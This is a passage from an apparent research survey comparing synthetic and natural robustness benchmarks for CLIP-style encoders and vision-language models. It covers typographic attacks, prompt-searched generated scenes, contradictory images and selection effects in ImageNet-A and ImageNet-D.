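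The two versions also tend to mislead a model on the same images. Encoders that scored over 90% with the word covered classified an average of 648 images correctly in both versions and 341 incorrectly in both, so the outcome was the same for 85% of the images. If the two outcomes were unrelated, they would match only a little over half the time. The digital word misled an encoder in 95% of the cases where the handwritten word did, but the handwritten word misled it in only 69% of the cases where the digital word did, so the digital word has the same effect on encoders but a stronger one.

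For the 12 models that answer in words, handwritten and digital text led to the same outcome on 81% of images. Average accuracy was 72% with handwriting and 74% with digital text, so the digital text misled these models no more than the handwriting did.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic attacks closely resemble real ones. Their results support this better for the ranking of models than for the size of the drop. SigLIP, OpenCLIP and OpenAI's CLIP rank in the same order in both tests, but CLIP's ViT-B/32 loses 36 points to handwriting and 63 to digital text, so a purely synthetic test would badly overstate its weakness to real notes. One likely reason for the larger drop is that a clean font is easier to read than handwriting, but SynthSCAM can't be used to test this because it has only one font.

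This agreement doesn't validate synthetic images in general, because the harmful part of the picture here is a readable word. A program can reproduce a word almost exactly while leaving the object as the camera recorded it. When software renders an elephant or generates a backpack, the object itself is synthetic, and there is no photograph of that same object for comparison. The covered-note scores also don't show whether digital editing does other harm, because telling a clock from a taxi is so easy that a model could lose some detail and still score 99%.

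### Why some models follow the word

Misleading words should not affect an encoder that can't read, and they seem not to affect some of the weakest encoders in the study. A ViT-B/32 trained on a medium-sized sample of CommonPool, a collection of web images, scored 88.1% with the word covered, 89.8% with handwriting and 90.7% with digital text. These small gains suggest that the words did not harm its performance. A high score on SCAM can therefore mean either that an encoder recognises objects despite the text or that it has not learned to read.

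The effect of patch size is consistent with this. A vision transformer divides the image into square patches, and smaller patches preserve finer detail. Among encoders trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B/32, which uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, scored 74.7% on images with handwritten words, compared with 69.2% for ViT-B/16 and 62.5% for ViT-L/14. Accuracy also fell as the note took up more of the picture.

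Training data seems to matter too. On handwritten words, ViT-B/16 scored 39.7% with OpenAI's training, 69.2% with LAION-2B and 91.8% with a subset of CommonPool whose captions overlap with ImageNet class names. Westerhoff and colleagues attribute such differences to the data, but the amount of training also varied. Judging by the published models' names, the LAION-2B encoder was trained on about 34 billion image samples and the CommonPool encoder on one billion, so the CommonPool encoder may have had too little training to learn to recognize text as well.

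Adversarial fine-tuning also makes models worse at reading text in images, as LLaVA's TextVQA scores showed, so misleading words might harm FARE4 less than CLIP. A test with only two options would show directly whether this is so, but the 99 encoders include neither FARE nor TeCoA.

The language model makes a large difference with misleading words. On the handwritten set, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels scores 34% by itself, 58% in the two smaller LLaVA-NeXT models and 85% in the largest. Westerhoff and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger language model. On stylised photographs and ImageNet-D, however, the 34-billion-parameter version did worse than the 13-billion one. This may be because a photograph with a misleading note still shows the whole object. The encoder's features would then contain both the object and the word, and a capable language model could work out which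 one the question is about. When a strange texture or background obscures the object, the language model would get less information about it.

However, adding a language model doesn't guarantee an improvement. LLaVA with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored only 39.5%. Telling the models not to be fooled by typographic attacks barely changed their results.

Westerhoff and colleagues trained a LLaVA model with a CLIP-style encoder that loses 25 points to handwriting, compared with 65 for the usual encoder of the same size. The new model was not clearly more robust, and its overall performance fell, though they describe the experiment as preliminary. *Robust-LLaVA* had earlier reported that an adversarially pre-trained encoder helped LLaVA withstand misleading text, but that text was in images designed to elicit harmful answers, a different task from naming an object.

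### Searching for prompts that cause errors

Typographic attacks don't change the object in the photograph. In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead searched for text prompts that make an image generator produce whole scenes a classifier gets wrong. They generated images of ten kinds of animal with Midjourney, a commercial generator. Each prompt had a fixed structure with slots for details such as the number of animals, their colour and posture, and the weather.

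The search starts with 20 random prompts for each animal and generates eight images from each. It scores a prompt $p$ by the share of its images that the classifier gets wrong, plus a small bonus:

$$\text{score}(p)=\text{error rate}(p)+0.1\,\cos\big(\phi(x_p),\psi(t_y)\big).$$

Here $x_p$ is a generated image and $t_y$ is a sentence such as "a photo of a cat". The program recombines words from high-scoring prompts, drops some words used in the worst ones, and repeats this for up to eight rounds.

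The bonus uses CLIP to keep the animal recognisable. It can add at most 0.1 to the score, less than the 0.125 gained from one more misclassified image out of eight. Even so, when ten volunteers rated how strongly the images showed the intended animal, the average was 8.1 out of 10 with the bonus and 3.3 without it. Without the bonus, a search would evidently find many images that fool a classifier because they barely show the animal, and it would be unfair to count those as errors.

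The next table gives the percentage of images that a ResNet-101 misclassified, first with ordinary ImageNet training and then after fine-tuning on photographs of the ten animals.

| Prompts | ImageNet training | Fine-tuned on the ten animals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, naming only the animal | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Random words in the slots | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| Words found by the search | 84.7 | 85.7 |

Generated images alone therefore cause few errors. For the ImageNet-trained network, random details add 32 points to the error rate, and the search adds another 48. As with ImageNet-D, much of the final gap comes from selecting for model errors, although here the search selects prompts rather than individual images.

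Words such as "green", "foggy" and "stretching" were especially common in the successful prompts. To test whether they also lead to errors on photographs, Zhu and colleagues searched Google for scenes such as a horse on a foggy day. ResNet-101 misclassified 42% of the 50 photographs found this way, compared with 14% of 50 found using random words. In a similar test with generated images, the error rates were 72.9% with the misleading words and 29.3% with random words.

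The harmful words roughly tripled the errors on photographs and multiplied those on generated images by 2.5. So the search found conditions that are also difficult in real life, but the generated scenes caused more errors in absolute terms. This evidence is weaker than SCAM's because the photographs and generated images don't show the same scenes, and some subjects, such as green dogs, are hard to find in photographs.

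Images that Zhu and colleagues optimised against a ResNet fooled nine other classifiers 86% to 92% of the time, and fooled a Swin-L and a ConvNeXt-L 88% and 91% of the time. The paper describes these last two networks as adversarially trained, but it cites only the work that introduced their designs and gives no perturbation budget, so it is unclear how they were hardened. If the description is right, adversarial training gave them no visible protection, though neither is a robust CLIP encoder.

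### Standard and robust CLIP on generated scenes

Jia and colleagues brought these methods together in their audit of 22 models, which included three OpenAI CLIP models, six FARE and TeCoA encoders and four versions of SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP. They compared classification on ordinary ImageNet photographs with classification on four harder sets:

- ImageNet-A contains difficult but unmodified photographs.
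- RTA-100 contains 1,000 photographs of objects with real misleading labels attached, in 100 categories.
- ImageNet-typo adds misleading digital words to ImageNet photographs.
- LangAdv contains animal scenes that Jia and colleagues generated with the prompt search, using the open generator Z-Image in place of Midjourney.

They call all four scenarios "natural adversarial". Only ImageNet-A and RTA-100 are natural shifts in the usual sense, since ImageNet-typo contains edited photographs and LangAdv contains generated images.

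LangAdv appears to be the only published test of FARE and TeCoA on fully generated images. Jia and colleagues found that robust CLIP was generally less accurate than standard CLIP on challenging or "linguistically perturbed" inputs, which presumably include LangAdv. The two had comparable accuracy on ImageNet itself. SigLIP 2 did best overall.

In the paper's text, standard CLIP averages 38.25% on LangAdv, while robust CLIP averages 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100. The first figure may be the size of a drop rather than a score, because it appears in brackets after a statement that CLIP's performance drops.

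The 38.25% figure is almost certainly an accuracy rather than a drop in accuracy. Jia and colleagues measure classification by top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model ranks the correct class first, and they write in their next sentence that robust CLIP has "even lower accuracy" before giving its two scores. Robust CLIP's 34.17% also falls within the 20% to 41% that Wang and colleagues measured for FARE and TeCoA on ImageNet-A. Reading the figure as a drop would change little, because a drop of 38.25 points from the 75.5% that CLIP's ViT-L/14 scores on ImageNet would leave about 37%.

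The three scores do not allow a comparison of standard and robust CLIP on the same set. For the natural sets, the table therefore combines robust CLIP's averages from the audit with scores for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from Wang and colleagues (ImageNet-A) and Westerhoff and colleagues (RTA-100). The LangAdv score is the audit's average for standard CLIP. All values are accuracies in per cent.

| Test set | Kind of shift | Standard CLIP | Robust CLIP |
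|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Natural | 70.8 | 34.2 |
| RTA-100 | Natural | 36.9, with two options | 31.6 |
| LangAdv | Synthetic | 38.3 | Apparently lower |

On RTA-100, the standard model's score is a rough ceiling, because choosing between two options is easier than choosing among 100 categories. If Jia and colleagues' list of categories included the written words, CLIP's ViT-L/14 would have scored about 37% at most in their test. Hardening that encoder would then lower accuracy by about 5 points on real misleading words, compared with around 37 points on ImageNet-A. Standard CLIP has much less accuracy to lose on misleading words because it already does so badly with them.

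These differences are only estimates, because the audit's averages combine dissimilar models. FARE and TeCoA encoders differ widely on ImageNet-A, and standard CLIP models also vary. On RTA-100 with two options, the smaller ViT-B/32 scores 51.4%, well above ViT-L/14, so including smaller models in the CLIP average could make robust CLIP's loss look larger.

The evidence therefore does not show whether adversarial training reduces accuracy more on synthetic images or on natural ones. The loss differs greatly even between the two natural sets. On LangAdv, CLIP starts at 38% and random guessing among ten animals scores 10%, so an encoder could lose only 28 points before it did no better than chance. Adversarial training could do more damage on these generated scenes than on ImageNet-A photographs and still show a smaller loss in points.

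LangAdv also has no easy version for comparison. Jia and colleagues use ImageNet as the clean comparison, but it has 1,000 classes, and its photographs differ from the generated scenes in almost every respect. It would be more useful to compare CLIP and FARE on images from plain, random and searched prompts, the three types used in the 2024 study. If FARE matched CLIP on plain prompts but fell behind on random ones, the problem would be the unusual scenes rather than the generator.

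The search may also have favoured some encoders. Jia and colleagues report that the target classifier misclassified over 84% of the images, but they don't name the classifier. CLIP's average of 38% suggests that the target was another model or only one of the CLIP models. The search also used CLIP to reward similarity to the correct sentence, which favoured images that a CLIP encoder could match with the right animal. This could help standard CLIP slightly more than SigLIP 2 or an encoder that adversarial training has moved away from CLIP.

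Jia and colleagues report 160 images per animal in one part of the paper and 100 in another, so the size of the set is also unclear. They may have selected the 100 from the 160, but they don't explain how. The number of prompts probably matters more for the reliability of the scores. The set has only about 200 different descriptions, 20 for each of ten animals, and images from the same description are likely to cause the same errors. For a score of 38%, the uncertainty is about 3 points either way if we treat 1,000 images as independent, but nearly 7 points if we treat each prompt as a single observation.

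When an image contains a misleading word, standard CLIP's heatmap shifts from the object to the text. Robust CLIP's heatmap is smoother and less concentrated, but the text still affects it. Jia and colleagues also switched off individual attention heads, the parts of a vision transformer that combine information from different patches. Certain heads in CLIP responded strongly to writing, but the failures on ImageNet-A and LangAdv had no consistent pattern across heads. The two kinds of error may therefore have different causes inside the encoder, which is another reason not to assume that SCAM's close match between real and synthetic text extends to generated scenes.

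### Segmentation and question answering

The generated scenes also lowered performance in the audit's other two tasks. In segmentation, all models did reasonably well on ordinary photographs but much worse on generated scenes and photographs with digitally added words. SigLIP 2 was the most robust. The added words affected BLIP-2 relatively little, but its segmentation was poor overall, especially on ImageNet-A and the generated scenes.

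Performance on question answering declined similarly. SigLIP 2 again had the most stable results, and the BLIP-2 models with FLAN-T5 as their language model were more robust to misleading words and generated scenes than those with OPT. SigLIP 2's advantage here may not come from its encoder alone, because Jia and colleagues tested it inside PaLiGemma 2, which includes a modern language model, while the CLIP encoders fed an older question-answering network.

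Software also produced the reference answers for the generated scenes in both tasks. An automatic segmentation system marked the objects, and GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers. If either made a mistake on an unusual scene, a model that interpreted the scene correctly would lose points.

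## Generated images that contradict what models expect

Researchers often use image generators to make pictures of things that are rarely photographed, such as a five-legged dog or a mug covered in fur. When a VLM misreads such a picture, the cause could be the unusual content or the visual differences between generated images and photographs.

To separate the two, researchers need ordinary images, which show what a viewer would expect, and contradictory images, which change a familiar detail so that the expected answer is wrong. The drop in accuracy $A$ from ordinary photographs to contradictory generated images then has two parts:

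$$A_{\text{photo}}^{\text{ord}}-A_{\text{gen}}^{\text{con}}=\underbrace{\big[A_{\text{photo}}^{\text{ord}}-A_{\text{gen}}^{\text{ord}}\big]}_{\text{appearance}}+\underbrace{\big[A_{\text{gen}}^{\text{ord}}-A_{\text{gen}}^{\text{con}}\big]}_{\text{content}}.$$

To measure the effect of appearance, a study must compare photographs with generated images of the same ordinary scenes, and to measure the effect of content, it must compare ordinary and contradictory images from the same generator. Most studies make only one of these comparisons.

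### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count parts of familiar things. They had an image generator draw 91 animals and add a leg to each. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, usually by changing one element. The models answered every question about 66 unmodified images correctly, but averaged 17% accuracy on the main test and about 2% on the animals with an extra leg. About 76% of all answers on the main test matched what one would expect from prior knowledge or the surrounding pattern.

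The generated appearance of the images is unlikely to be the main cause, because the models also failed on flags and boards drawn with ordinary code. The familiar wrong answers also suggest that the models relied on expectation, although a model that can't make out the legs might default to the usual number. Blanking out the background nearly doubled accuracy, so the models could evidently use more of the detail than their first answers suggested.

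Those scores are already dated. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model, reaches 60% on the same benchmark.

### SABRE's paired images

That newer score comes from Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SABRE*, who built a harder test with recent image generators. Two of its four parts consist of image pairs, an original and an edited version, with 100 pairs in each part:

- Context: the edit replaces a small object in a busy scene with an unexpected one of similar size or shape. In one pair, a roll of tape on a warehouse shelf becomes a bagel.
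- Texture: the edit gives an object the wrong material but keeps its shape, as when a ceramic mug becomes furry.

Each pair comes with four yes/no questions, two per image. For the mug, the questions are whether it has a ceramic surface and whether it has a furry one. The correct answers are yes and no for the original image, and no and yes for the edited one. A pair counts as correct only if all four answers are right, so random guessing scores about 6% and always answering "yes" scores zero.

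Lan and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.5 27B and Grok 4.3. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets.

| Question | Correct answer | Texture | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image: is the expected material or object visible? | Yes | 98.8 (98–100) | 90.5 (72–99) |
| Original image: is the unexpected one visible? | No | 99.7 (99–100) | 79.0 (62–94) |
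| Edited image: is the expected one visible? | No | 55.8 (30–81) | 11.7 (0–33) |
| Edited image: is the unexpected one visible? | Yes | 67.0 (58–82) | 72.3 (52–88) |
| All four correct | – | 41.0 (28–52) | 4.2 (0–10) |

The texture results are strong evidence against the idea that models generally fail because of how generated images look. The original images were generated, and every model identified their materials almost perfectly. Accuracy fell only when the material was changed to an unusual one.

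The context results are harder to interpret. In the edited images, the models usually noticed the new object, but 88% of their answers wrongly reported that the old one was still there. This could be because the models expect tape in a warehouse. However, 21% of answers about the original images wrongly reported the unexpected object, and a warehouse gives no reason to expect a bagel. The objects are small and similar by design, so the models probably also confuse them by sight.

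In SABRE's third part, models must count parts of objects, such as the legs of a five-legged chair, and accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%. The fourth part tests whether models answer that they can't tell when a question is about something the image doesn't show, such as the contents of a closed box. The average over all four parts ranged from 17.8% for Grok 4.3 to 31.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These scores exaggerate how often models fail on unusual images in general, because SABRE filters for difficulty using Gemini 3.5 Flash as the surrogate model. The same model scores between 60% and 90% on five similar older benchmarks. But the filtering can't explain the near-perfect scores on the original texture images, since selecting for failures would tend to lower them.

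Gemini 3.5 Flash answered all four questions correctly for 52% of the texture pairs, although the filter should have removed them. Reviewers could repair images and revise answers after filtering, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

The reviewers checked that each edit had worked, that the rest of the scene was unchanged and that the questions had clear answers. Lan and colleagues estimate that of every 50 context pairs that reached this stage, 30 passed as they were, 10 passed after repairs and 10 failed. The review screen displayed the intended answers and Gemini's predictions, so this was a weaker check than asking people to answer without seeing them.

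Lan and colleagues also required the models to answer immediately and switched off extended reasoning in at least four of the six, so the scores may not apply to the same models when they have time to reason. In the earlier counting study, longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on a subset of questions, but beyond that point, even longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy.

### Do edited photographs cause the same errors?

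Lan and colleagues tested the effect of appearance directly by editing 20 real photographs in the same way as the generated images in the counting part. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 6 of the 20 correctly (30%), compared with 26 of 100 generated images. They conclude that artefacts of image generation are not the main source of difficulty.

The result fits that conclusion but can't establish it. With only 20 photographs, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points, so a moderate effect of appearance could easily go unnoticed. Software also added the extra part in both sets, so the comparison tests only whether the rest of the picture needs to be a photograph.

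Filtering may also distort the comparison. SABRE's procedure screens uploaded photographs the same way as generated images. If it did so here, both sets contain mainly images that Gemini had already failed on, and their scores would be similarly low whatever effect appearance has. Testing the photographs before and after editing, without a filter, would be more informative.

### Ordinary and contradictory images from one generator

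Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled for appearance better in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They had Gemini redraw ordinary pictures from existing datasets, or draw new ones, and then edit some of them so that a familiar detail was wrong. The ordinary and contradictory images therefore have the visual style of the same family of generators.

The test has 650 ordinary and 510 contradictory images and covers five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, giving the direction an object faces, and describing where one object is relative to another. For example, a contradictory image shows a stop sign as a diamond instead of an octagon.

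Two annotators answered the questions without seeing the intended answers. An image stayed in the test only if both chose the intended answer and found no serious visual fault. They rejected 426 of 936 contradictory candidate images, or 46%. The rejection rate was 64% for leg counting but only 10% for sign shapes. Without such checks, a test that uses animals with extra legs could consist largely of ambiguous or badly drawn images.

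The next table shows the percentage accuracy of two open models, calculated from a breakdown of which questions each answered correctly. The second column is the number of solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Examples | Ordinary images | Contradictory images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0 | 86.9 | 60.9 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 16 | 85.4 | 76.0 | 9.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 88.3 | 67.1 | 21.2 |
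| Gemma 4 31B | 16 | 87.5 | 86.1 | 1.4 |

Without examples, both models score over 20 points lower on contradictory images than on the other set. The two sets share the same look, so that can't explain the difference. The exact gap is uncertain because the published numbers don't fully agree. Combining Qwen's scores on the five tasks with the stated number of images gives an accuracy of about 50% on contradictory images, rather than the published 61%.

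The gap also depends heavily on the task. Qwen's accuracy falls from 91.7% to 70.0% on colour and from 83.2% to 41.2% on object position. It counts legs correctly in 4.2% of contradictory images.

The drop in the direction score, from 93.3% to 45.9%, is weaker evidence that models fail because an image contradicts what they expect. The ordinary objects all face front, back, left or right, while the contradictory ones all face up or down. A model that rarely answers "up" or "down" would fail on the contradictory images even if it had no expectation about the particular object.

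Editing could also explain part of the gap, since the contradictory images went through an extra round of changes. The annotators rejected images with visible seams or texture faults, but a model might still respond to faults that people don't notice.

The control measures the effect of content but not of appearance. Wang, Wu and colleagues call the ordinary images "real", although Gemini generated all of them, and they don't report scores on the original photographs. Redrawing the photographs would have lowered Qwen's score by about 10 points if it had scored 97% on the originals, and not at all if it had scored 87%. The gap between ordinary and contradictory images would be the same in either case.

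Appearance and content might also interact. A generated extra leg could be harder for a model to detect than a real one, even if generated animals are otherwise as easy to recognise as photographed ones. Photographs of real but unusual subjects, such as dogs that have lost a leg, would help test this.

### Why examples in the prompt are informative

In-context learning puts solved examples in the prompt before the actual question and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The examples here were other images from the same task with their correct answers, balanced across the possible answers and, where possible, between ordinary and contradictory images.

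With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 32B gained 15 points on contradictory images and lost about 2 on ordinary ones. The largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion parameters, gained 27 points on contradictory images and 3 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen on both kinds of image, though it had less room to rise on ordinary ones.

Examples can't restore visual details that the encoder has lost, so the improvement suggests that the models already had much of the information they needed but tended to give the familiar answer. The examples may also have helped partly by signalling that unusual answers were likely. This could explain why Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy fell by 4 points on ordinary colours and 7 points on ordinary leg counts.

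A second experiment supports this explanation. Wang, Wu and colleagues found the parts of the image representation that stood for the object's identity, such as "peacock", and blocked the model from using them while it wrote the answer. With no examples in the prompt, this raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy from 32% to 46% on counting and from 80% to 95% on colour. Blocking the same number of random parts lowered counting accuracy to 28% and raised colour accuracy only to 84%. If poor drawing had made the legs or colours unreadable, hiding the animal's identity should not have helped.

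However, expectation doesn't explain every error, and some of the errors on animals with extra legs are probably ordinary counting errors. Even with 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 32B counted the legs correctly in only 36% of contradictory images, compared with 70% for Gemma 4 31B. Examples also helped less when the animal had four or five legs. In a separate test with 8 to 16 simple shapes, which had no familiar number to mislead the model, examples didn't reliably improve counting.

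None of these studies tested a VLM with a robust CLIP encoder. Such an encoder might handle objects made of unexpected materials especially badly if adversarial training has made it discard fine detail, such as the fibres that make a mug look furry. In that case, examples in the prompt would help less, because the image vectors would no longer contain that detail.

### Comparing photographs with generated versions

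The effect of appearance is easy to misjudge when photographs and synthetic images come with different questions. In 2024, Verma, Saeidi and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models across Distribution Shifts and Augmentations* that three models scored lower on CLEVR, which uses rendered images of simple solids, than on VQAv2, which uses photographs. LLaVA scored about 73% on VQAv2 and 53% on CLEVR, InstructBLIP 71% and 44%, and LLaMA-Adapter V2 57% and about 51%.

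These gaps don't isolate the effect of synthetic images, because the questions differ too. A typical question about a photograph is whether there is a fork on the plate, while CLEVR may ask whether any object has the same material as the yellow sphere. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that CLEVR's questions require different skills. In their results, accuracy also varied with image content when every image was rendered. On questions about shape, InstructBLIP scored 72% when all the objects in an image had the same shape and 44% when the shapes differed.

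Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, made a closer comparison by asking the same questions about photographs and generated versions of them. They used GPT-4V to describe the photographs, generated new versions from the descriptions with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and kept the versions that best matched the originals. The questions asked whether particular objects were present. When the absent objects in the questions were chosen at random, LLaVA-1.5 scored 90.0% on the photographs and 84.4% on the generated versions. The other four models also did worse on the generated versions, by 1 to 8 points.

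LLaVA-1.5's error rates on these questions suggest no increase in hallucination (reporting things that aren't there), although the paper describes the result that way. Because half the questions concern objects that should be present, one can calculate from the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers that LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reported absent objects about 11% of the time on both kinds of image. But it recognised 91% of the objects that should have been present in the photographs and only 80% in the generated versions. Either the model overlooked more objects in the generated images, or the generator had left some out despite the automatic checks. In the second case, the labels were wrong, a problem that also affects images with edited backgrounds.

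Newer generators may have reduced the effect of appearance. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about everyday culture, such as which region a food belongs to. Accuracy on images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was only 1.7% lower than on photographs that people had selected. The ordinary and contradictory images above came from a generator in the same family, so redrawing the ordinary ones may also have lowered accuracy only slightly.

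That inference is uncertain because the cultural questions test different abilities. The generator's prompt also included the question, the correct answer and the region, so the generator may have added helpful clues, such as typical tableware or surroundings. Those clues could have hidden a larger drop in performance caused by the images' generated appearance.

A newer benchmark, *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), could provide a more direct comparison. It pairs each original image, either from the web or generated, with a contradictory version. Scoring the web and generated originals separately would show the effect of appearance, if the two groups had similar subjects and questions.

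## How synthetic gaps compare with natural ones and why they differ

The accuracy losses from natural and synthetic shifts overlap widely. The table lists gaps for standard models, ordered from the largest gain to the largest loss, and each gap comes from a single study. The reference set is the ImageNet validation photographs, except for repainted backgrounds, where it is the unedited photographs, and misleading words, where it is the same scenes with the word covered. "Pilot study" stands for *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*.

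| Shifted set | Kind | Model | Study | Classes and answer format | Selection by models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pool, backgrounds | Synthetic | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Zhang and colleagues | 113, zero-shot | None | −21.2 |
| ImageNet-9 | Synthetic | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Zhang and colleagues | 9, zero-shot | None | −17.2 |
| Class-label backgrounds | Synthetic | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Malik and colleagues | 500, zero-shot | Seven classifiers right on the originals | −4.3 |
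| ObjectNet | Natural | LLaVA-1.5 | Zhang and colleagues | 113, two options in words | None | 10.4 |
| ObjectNet | Natural | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Zhang and colleagues | 113, zero-shot | None | 13.1 |
| ImageNet-D | Synthetic | LLaVA-1.5 | Zhang and colleagues | 113, two options in words | Four models wrong | 17.1 |
| ImageNet-A | Natural | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Pilot study | 200, zero-shot | ResNet-50 wrong | 17.6 |
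| Coloured backgrounds | Synthetic | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Malik and colleagues | 500, zero-shot | Seven classifiers right on the originals | 18.4 |
| ImageNet-C | Synthetic | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Pilot study | 1,000, zero-shot | None | 23.1 |
| Rendered objects, varied backgrounds | Synthetic | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | Bordes and colleagues | 151, zero-shot | None | 39.8 |
| Adversarial backgrounds | Synthetic | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Malik and colleagues | 500, zero-shot | Seven classifiers right on the originals | 44.5 |
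| ImageNet-D | Synthetic | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Zhang and colleagues | 113, zero-shot | Four models wrong | 46.1 |
| Filtered ImageNet | Natural | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Zhang and colleagues | Not stated, zero-shot | Same four models wrong | 56.9 |
| Handwritten word | Natural | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Westerhoff and colleagues | 2 per image, zero-shot | None | 57.9 |
| Digital word | Synthetic | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Westerhoff and colleagues | 2 per image, zero-shot | None | 77.4 |

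These models lose between 10 and 58 points of accuracy on unmodified photographs, while on synthetic images the change ranges from a gain of 21 points to a loss of 77. Some of that range comes from differences in the number of classes. In ImageNet-9, objects are pasted onto new backgrounds, which should make them harder to recognise, but CLIP has only nine broad classes to choose from and scores 17 points higher than on ImageNet.

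The comparison between ObjectNet and ImageNet-D also depends on the model. CLIP ViT-B/16 loses 3.5 times as many points on ImageNet-D as on ObjectNet, but LLaVA-1.5 loses only 1.6 times as many. A likely reason is that three CLIP encoders helped to choose the images in ImageNet-D. Guessing doesn't explain the difference, because the usual correction for two options doubles both of LLaVA-1.5's gaps and leaves their ratio unchanged.

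### How much of a large gap comes from selection?

ImageNet-A is a useful comparison for ImageNet-D because the images in both were selected for causing models to fail, but ImageNet-A contains only real photographs. The next table uses accuracies from the pilot study to compare ImageNet-A with ObjectNet, whose images were not selected this way. Scores are in per cent and gaps in percentage points. The ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 classes, so the table somewhat understates the gaps for both datasets.

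| Network | Training | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet gap | ImageNet-A gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1 | 35.8 | 0.8 | 40.4 | 75.3 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 59.9 | 39.8 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 37.1 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 76.2 | 32.6 | 2.7 | 43.6 | 73.5 |
| ResNet-101 | CLIP | 62.3 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 18.2 | 32.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.2 | 51.1 | 50.6 | 33.1 | 33.6 |
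| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 66.9 | 53.5 | 49.4 | 13.5 | 17.6 |

The same photographs produce a gap of 75 points for one model and 18 for another. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the kind of network used to filter ImageNet-A, loses 35 points more on that dataset than on ObjectNet. ResNet-101 was not used in the filtering but loses almost as much, probably because its architecture and training are so similar. For an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16, the two gaps are nearly equal.

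CLIP's gap is 18 points on ImageNet-A and 46 points on ImageNet-D, but this doesn't show that generated images are much harder, because CLIP is unlike the model that filtered ImageNet-A and closely related to three of the four that filtered ImageNet-D. CLIP ViT-B/16 is related to those three models much as ResNet-101 is related to the model that filtered ImageNet-A, and ResNet-101 has a 73-point gap on ImageNet-A's real photographs.

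A fairer comparison applies the same filter to synthetic and real images. CLIP ViT-B/16 lost more accuracy on real ImageNet photographs that the four surrogates misclassified than on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues found the same for two models that answer in words. LLaVA lost 38 points on the real photographs and 30 on ImageNet-D, while MiniGPT-4 lost 24 and 17.

Unchecked labels on the photographs could account for some of that difference. If a model always fails on a mislabelled photograph, about half of the filtered photographs would need wrong labels to lower CLIP's score from 21.9% to 11.1%. But a filter this strict concentrates label errors, so if it kept 15% of ImageNet's photographs, wrong labels on 7 or 8% of the whole set would be enough. The result is good evidence that filtered photographs can produce a gap as large as ImageNet-D's, but weaker evidence that they are harder than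 ImageNet-D's images.

The gap on ImageNet-D can be split into the part that comes from using generated images and the part that comes from selecting them:

$$A_{\text{photo}}-A_{\text{kept}}=\big[A_{\text{photo}}-A_{\text{pool}}\big]+\big[A_{\text{pool}}-A_{\text{kept}}\big].$$

The accuracy $A_{\text{pool}}$ of ViT-B/16 on the unfiltered pool is unknown, but ViT-L/14 scored about 94% or more there. ViT-L/14 leads ViT-B/16 by 7 points on ImageNet and 12 on ObjectNet. Even if it led by 24 points on the pool, ViT-B/16 would score about 70% there, slightly above its 68% on ImageNet. The first term would then be negative, and selection would account for slightly more than the entire 46-point gap. This estimate is rough because CLIP probably had fewer class names to choose from on the pool than on ImageNet.

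CLIP does misclassify the selected images, but the gap measures its accuracy on the hardest few per cent of the pool, not how often generated images cause errors. Taori and colleagues likewise concluded from ImageNet-A that selecting images that a model misclassifies does not necessarily produce a harder shift. Fang and colleagues left ImageNet-A out of some of their comparisons because this selection distorts the trend used to measure effective robustness.

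### Does synthetic robustness predict natural robustness?

Before CLIP, researchers often tested robustness with corruptions and adversarial perturbations, hoping that progress on them would carry over to real photographs. In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested whether it did by evaluating 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions, with about a billion predictions in all. The classifiers included 78 standard models, 86 with some robustness method and 30 trained on extra data. The synthetic conditions covered 38 corruptions, style transfer and PGD attacks. The natural conditions were ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four tests made from video frames.

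Among the models with a robustness method or extra data, robustness to attacks was essentially unrelated to effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Robustness to corruptions was weakly correlated with it (0.24), accounting for only about 6% of the variation. No single synthetic test consistently predicted natural robustness, though some did better than the average. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur most closely tracked robustness on the newly collected test sets, but training on those two corruptions did not make models substantially more robust on those sets.

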